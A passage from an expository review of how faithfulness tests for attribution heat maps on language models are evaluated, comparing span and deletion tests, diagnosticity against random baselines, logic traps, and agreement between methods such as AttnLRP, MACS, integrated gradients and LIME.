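Taking the best of several rankings raises even random scores. In a passage of 169 tokens, the average length in this experiment, a single random ranking has an expected average precision of about 0.03 for a one-token answer. The best of ten random rankings would average about 0.18. The random baseline's score of 0.113 is therefore probably inflated too. Part of the excess may instead come from the formula in the appendix, which counts a passage token as part of the answer if it occurs anywhere in the answer. For "movement of the monsoon trough", every "of" and "the" in the passage would count.

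AtMan does not get this benefit because it produces one heat map for the whole response. The scoring rule may partly explain why it scored below MACS and AttnLRP on the span test. For the other methods, the deletion test used scores averaged over all steps, so the two tests evaluated different heat maps from the same method. This makes any disagreement between the tests harder to interpret.

In 97.68 percent of cases, MACS's best step came before the model began to write the answer. Lan and colleagues take this as a sign that MACS detects the model looking up the answer in advance. It also means that most of the best-scoring heat maps explain the choice of an earlier word, not the answer. In their example, the model writes "Normandy is located in" before it writes "France", and the heat maps for those earlier words already highlight "France" in the passage. The span test cannot determine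 whether "France" influenced the choice of "located". A fairer version would fix the step in advance, for instance at the first token of the answer.

MACS may have had one more small advantage. Lan and colleagues compared variants of their method on the same questions with the same span score. When they averaged the weights across heads instead of taking the highest, the score fell from 0.601 to 0.570, almost exactly AttnLRP's level. If they used these results to choose the design, MACS's lead over AttnLRP would partly reflect that choice.

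### Deletion results on other texts

Achtibat and colleagues tested more methods, but they used different tasks for their deletion tests and their span tests. In the deletion tests, Llama 2-7b classified film reviews and predicted the next word of Wikipedia articles. The table gives the area between the two deletion curves, which is about zero for a random ranking. The last column ranks the methods by top-1 accuracy on SQuAD spans with Mixtral.

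| Method | Film reviews | Wikipedia | Rank on SQuAD spans |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 2.50 ± 0.05 | 10.93 ± 0.13 | 1 |
| CP-LRP | 1.72 ± 0.04 | 7.85 ± 0.12 | 7 |
| Gradient-weighted rollout | 1.61 ± 0.05 | 9.79 ± 0.14 | 2 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.23 ± 0.05 | 4.05 ± 0.13 | 5 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.25 ± 0.05 | −2.22 ± 0.14 | 8 |
| Gradient times input | 0.12 ± 0.05 | 0.18 ± 0.13 | 6 |
| Random scores | −0.01 ± 0.05 | −0.07 ± 0.13 | 10 |
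| AtMan | −0.20 ± 0.05 | 3.31 ± 0.15 | 3 |
| Attention rollout | −0.64 ± 0.05 | −3.49 ± 0.15 | 9 |
| Grad-CAM | −0.82 ± 0.05 | 2.01 ± 0.15 | 4 |

AtMan and Grad-CAM gave their top score to a token in the SQuAD answer more than 80 percent of the time, but their rankings on film reviews were worse than random. A method chosen for how well it finds SQuAD answers could therefore be a very poor choice for reviews.

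Span tests and deletion tests seem to measure related things, judging by the Wikipedia column. Leaving out random scores, the SQuAD spans have a rank correlation of 0.78 with the Wikipedia deletions, but only 0.35 with the film-review deletions. The correlation between the two deletion tests is also 0.78. These figures are rough because there are only nine methods, but the task seems to matter at least as much as the kind of test.

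Achtibat and colleagues likewise observe that AtMan and Grad-CAM do well on question answering and poorly on less structured tasks. This may be for the same reason that mean attention did well on short SQuAD answers and poorly on reviews, where the evidence is more spread out. Jantsch and colleagues held the model and the test constant, which makes this explanation more likely. In Achtibat and colleagues' data, the difference between Llama 2 and Mixtral could also have contributed.

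AttnLRP comes first in all three columns, which is better than succeeding on only one test. But its developers made the comparison, and Lan and colleagues' results do not show whether AttnLRP or MACS is better.

### Testing a test with random heat maps

*A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (Chan, Kong and Liang, 2022) begins with an example of two tests disagreeing, which raises the question of which to trust. For the sentence "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well", sufficiency ranked occlusion first and LIME last out of four attribution methods. A test based on how many words must be removed to change the model's decision ranked LIME first and occlusion last.

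Chan and colleagues introduced diagnosticity, the measure that Zhao and Aletras later applied to soft deletion. It is meant to be the probability that a test rates the more faithful of two heat maps higher. They estimated it from the pairs of real and random heat maps, assuming that the real one is more faithful. They built 8,000 such pairs for each dataset and model, using film reviews, single review sentences and news articles. The table gives the average percentage of pairs on which each test rated the real heat map higher, and the average number of extra model runs.

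| Test | BERT | Convolutional network | Model runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does removing the top word change the decision? | 8.1 | 10.5 | 1 |
| Share of words to remove before the decision changes | 67.6 | 64.0 | 39.4 |
| Sufficiency | 73.6 | 75.1 | 5 |
| Comprehensiveness | 76.7 | 75.5 | 5 |
| Correlation of scores with the effect of removal | 66.9 | 71.0 | 87.1 |
| Correlation when adding words back | 73.3 | 74.9 | 87.1 |

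Chan and colleagues recommend comprehensiveness and sufficiency because they do best and take little compute. The first test in the table does badly mainly because removing one word rarely changes the decision, so both heat maps usually get the same result, which counts against the test.

The weak point is the assumption that real heat maps are better than random ones. Let ε be the share of pairs in which this is false, D the test's true diagnosticity, and q the probability that it prefers the real heat map in those false pairs. Then

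measured diagnosticity = (1 − ε) · D + ε · q

Chan and colleagues use this to prove that the measured value is off by at most ε. They assume ε is small but cannot measure it. If ε is 0.2, a test with D = 0.75 and q = 0.5 has a measured value of 0.70, while a worse test with D = 0.70 and q = 0.9 has one of 0.74. The worse test scores higher because it favours real attribution methods even when they fail. Deletion tests might have this bias towards LIME and occlusion, which also score words by removing them.

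Zhao and Aletras found that the diagnosticity of comprehensiveness was only about half as high as Chan and colleagues had reported. Ties may explain part of the gap, and only two of Zhao and Aletras's four datasets, the review sentences and the news articles, were also in the earlier study. Zhao and Aletras also found that diagnosticity varied more between tasks than between attribution methods, and that the tests they compared ranked the methods differently. Chan and colleagues' result is therefore weak support for using comprehensiveness on SQuAD, which neither study included.

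Random scores are also a weak baseline. On SQuAD they rarely rank the answer first, so almost any test would reject them. The string-matching program would be a stronger baseline. An ordinary deletion test gives it a near-perfect score, so the test would seldom rate a faithful heat map higher, however high the test's diagnosticity against random scores. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) extends diagnosticity to explanations in words and, instead of relying on random baselines, uses models edited to change what they rely on. Models with planted markers could serve the same purpose for heat maps.

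### Three logic traps

In *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021) doubt that the usual tests can rank attribution methods. They describe three errors of reasoning and support each claim with an experiment.

One error is to treat the evidence a person would use as the true explanation of a model's answer. In one experiment, BERT was trained on RACE, a dataset of multiple-choice questions about passages, and reached an accuracy of 65.7 percent. When the questions were replaced with empty text, the model kept its original answer 64.0 percent of the time, usually with little loss of confidence. A person needs the question, so a heat map that agreed with people would often be wrong about this model.

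The second error is to use one attribution method as the ground truth for another. A deletion test that removes a single word computes the same thing as occlusion, so it measures how similar a heat map is to occlusion. Ju and colleagues tested three methods on short film-review sentences: occlusion, which deletes a word; Marg, which averages over likely replacements that BERT predicts for the word; and HEDGE, which scores a phrase by replacing the rest of the sentence with padding. For the first two tests, the table gives the average fall in the probability of the model's prediction. The test in the last column pads the unimportant words. Higher is better in every column.

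| Method | Delete top words | Replace top words using BERT | Pad unimportant words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.541 | 0.378 | 0.935 |
| Marg | 0.477 | 0.391 | 0.928 |
| HEDGE | 0.466 | 0.324 | 0.978 |

Each method wins on the test that most resembles it. Ju and colleagues conclude that researchers should not use such tests to compare attribution methods, which goes further than their data. HEDGE comes last whether the test deletes or replaces the top words, so those two tests partly agree. HEDGE won only after the researchers also switched the test from altering important words to altering unimportant ones. The gap between Marg and occlusion in the second column is small, and the paper gives no error margins. A more modest conclusion is that a win is weak evidence for a method if the test removes words in the same way the method does.

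The third error concerns consistency tests, which give a method a lower score if its heat map changes when someone rewords the text. The heat map may have changed because the model itself changed what it relies on. To show this, Ju and colleagues built a model with two parts, in which the first selects a fifth of the words and the second sees only those words. They then swapped words for synonyms, searching for versions that kept the prediction but changed the selection. With 10 percent of the words changed, the selections before and after had an average F1 overlap of only 0.32. For 31.8 percent of the sentences, they had no word in common.

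This weakens the inference that integrated gradients was at fault when its consistency scores in Wang and colleagues' tests were much worse on RoBERTa-large than on RoBERTa-base. The larger model might really use different words after a small edit. A failure of the method is still the more likely explanation, though, because Wang and colleagues' annotators made ordinary edits, while Ju and colleagues searched for the most disruptive synonyms.

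### Different meanings of faithfulness

Some disagreement would remain even if every test worked as intended, because researchers use the word "faithfulness" for different properties. Sarpong and Commey distinguish three: how the output responds when the top features are removed, whether the scores add up to the change in the output, and a causal sense that they trace to Jacovi and Goldberg. They also describe infidelity, the average squared difference between the summed scores of the deleted words and the actual effect of each deletion.

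The bridge example shows how far these can diverge. The probability of "1932" is 0.90 with the full input and, in the earlier example, 0.01 when every embedding is zero, so the scores should sum to 0.89. The scores from methods A and B each sum to 1, so both methods miss by 0.11. The string-matching program can meet the condition exactly by giving "1932" a score of 0.89 and every other word 0.

Infidelity separates A from B but does not expose the program. As in the example with random deletions, removing neither, either or both of "opened" and "1932" lowers the probability by 0, 0.30, 0.85 and 0.86:

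| Source of the scores | Predicted falls | Infidelity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Method A | 0, 0.25, 0.50, 0.75 | 0.034 |
| Method B | 0, 0.45, 0.30, 0.75 | 0.084 |
| String-matching program | 0, 0, 0.89, 0.89 | 0.023 |

The program wins because the answer word accounts for most of the effect, although the program provides no information about "opened". A study that reports only that a method is "more faithful" does not specify which of these properties it measured.

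Sarpong and Commey recommend using several different measures and reporting where they conflict. They cite earlier work in which the method that scored highest on one measure often scored lowest on another.

### When attribution methods agree

Another way to avoid choosing a test is to compare attribution methods with each other and trust them if they highlight the same words. This assumes that explanations faithful to the same model should agree, as Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2024) state in *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement*.

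One study compared six methods on a DistilBERT model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, taking the four highest-scoring tokens from each method. Integrated gradients, gradient times input and a combination of the two formed one group, in which about a tenth of the selected tokens were punctuation. Plain gradients, LIME and a version of SHAP formed the second group, which chose word classes similar to those human annotators chose. The methods that agreed most with other methods and with people shared these word-class preferences.

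Kamp and colleagues think the preference for punctuation comes from the attribution methods, not the model, because nearly every example consists of two sentences that each end in a full stop. If so, two methods can agree partly because they tend to select the same kinds of tokens, regardless of which tokens the model uses. Agreement also rises when the comparison uses phrases instead of single tokens, and selecting more tokens raises it artificially.

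Methods can even agree by construction. Sarpong and Commey note that a common form of LRP gives the same scores as gradient times input in a network that uses only ReLU units and has no constant terms. Identical heat maps from the two methods on such a network therefore count as one piece of evidence. LIME and SHAP use different formulas, but both run the model on damaged texts, so unfamiliar inputs can mislead them in the same way.

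High agreement would be especially easy to get on SQuAD. AttnLRP, for example, would nearly always agree with the string-matching program about where Mixtral's answer is. Agreement on the word "opened" would be more interesting, particularly between methods that rest on different assumptions and whose heat maps change when someone randomises the model's weights.

Disagreement is also ambiguous, since occlusion and Shapley values can divide the credit differently and both be right. Before treating a disagreement as a finding, Sarpong and Commey would check that both methods explain the same output, score the same units of text and use comparable reference inputs. They would then rerun each method with more computation to see how much of the difference is approximation error. Studies of integrated gradients, for example, use different numbers of steps, so even two heat maps made with that method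 may not be comparable.
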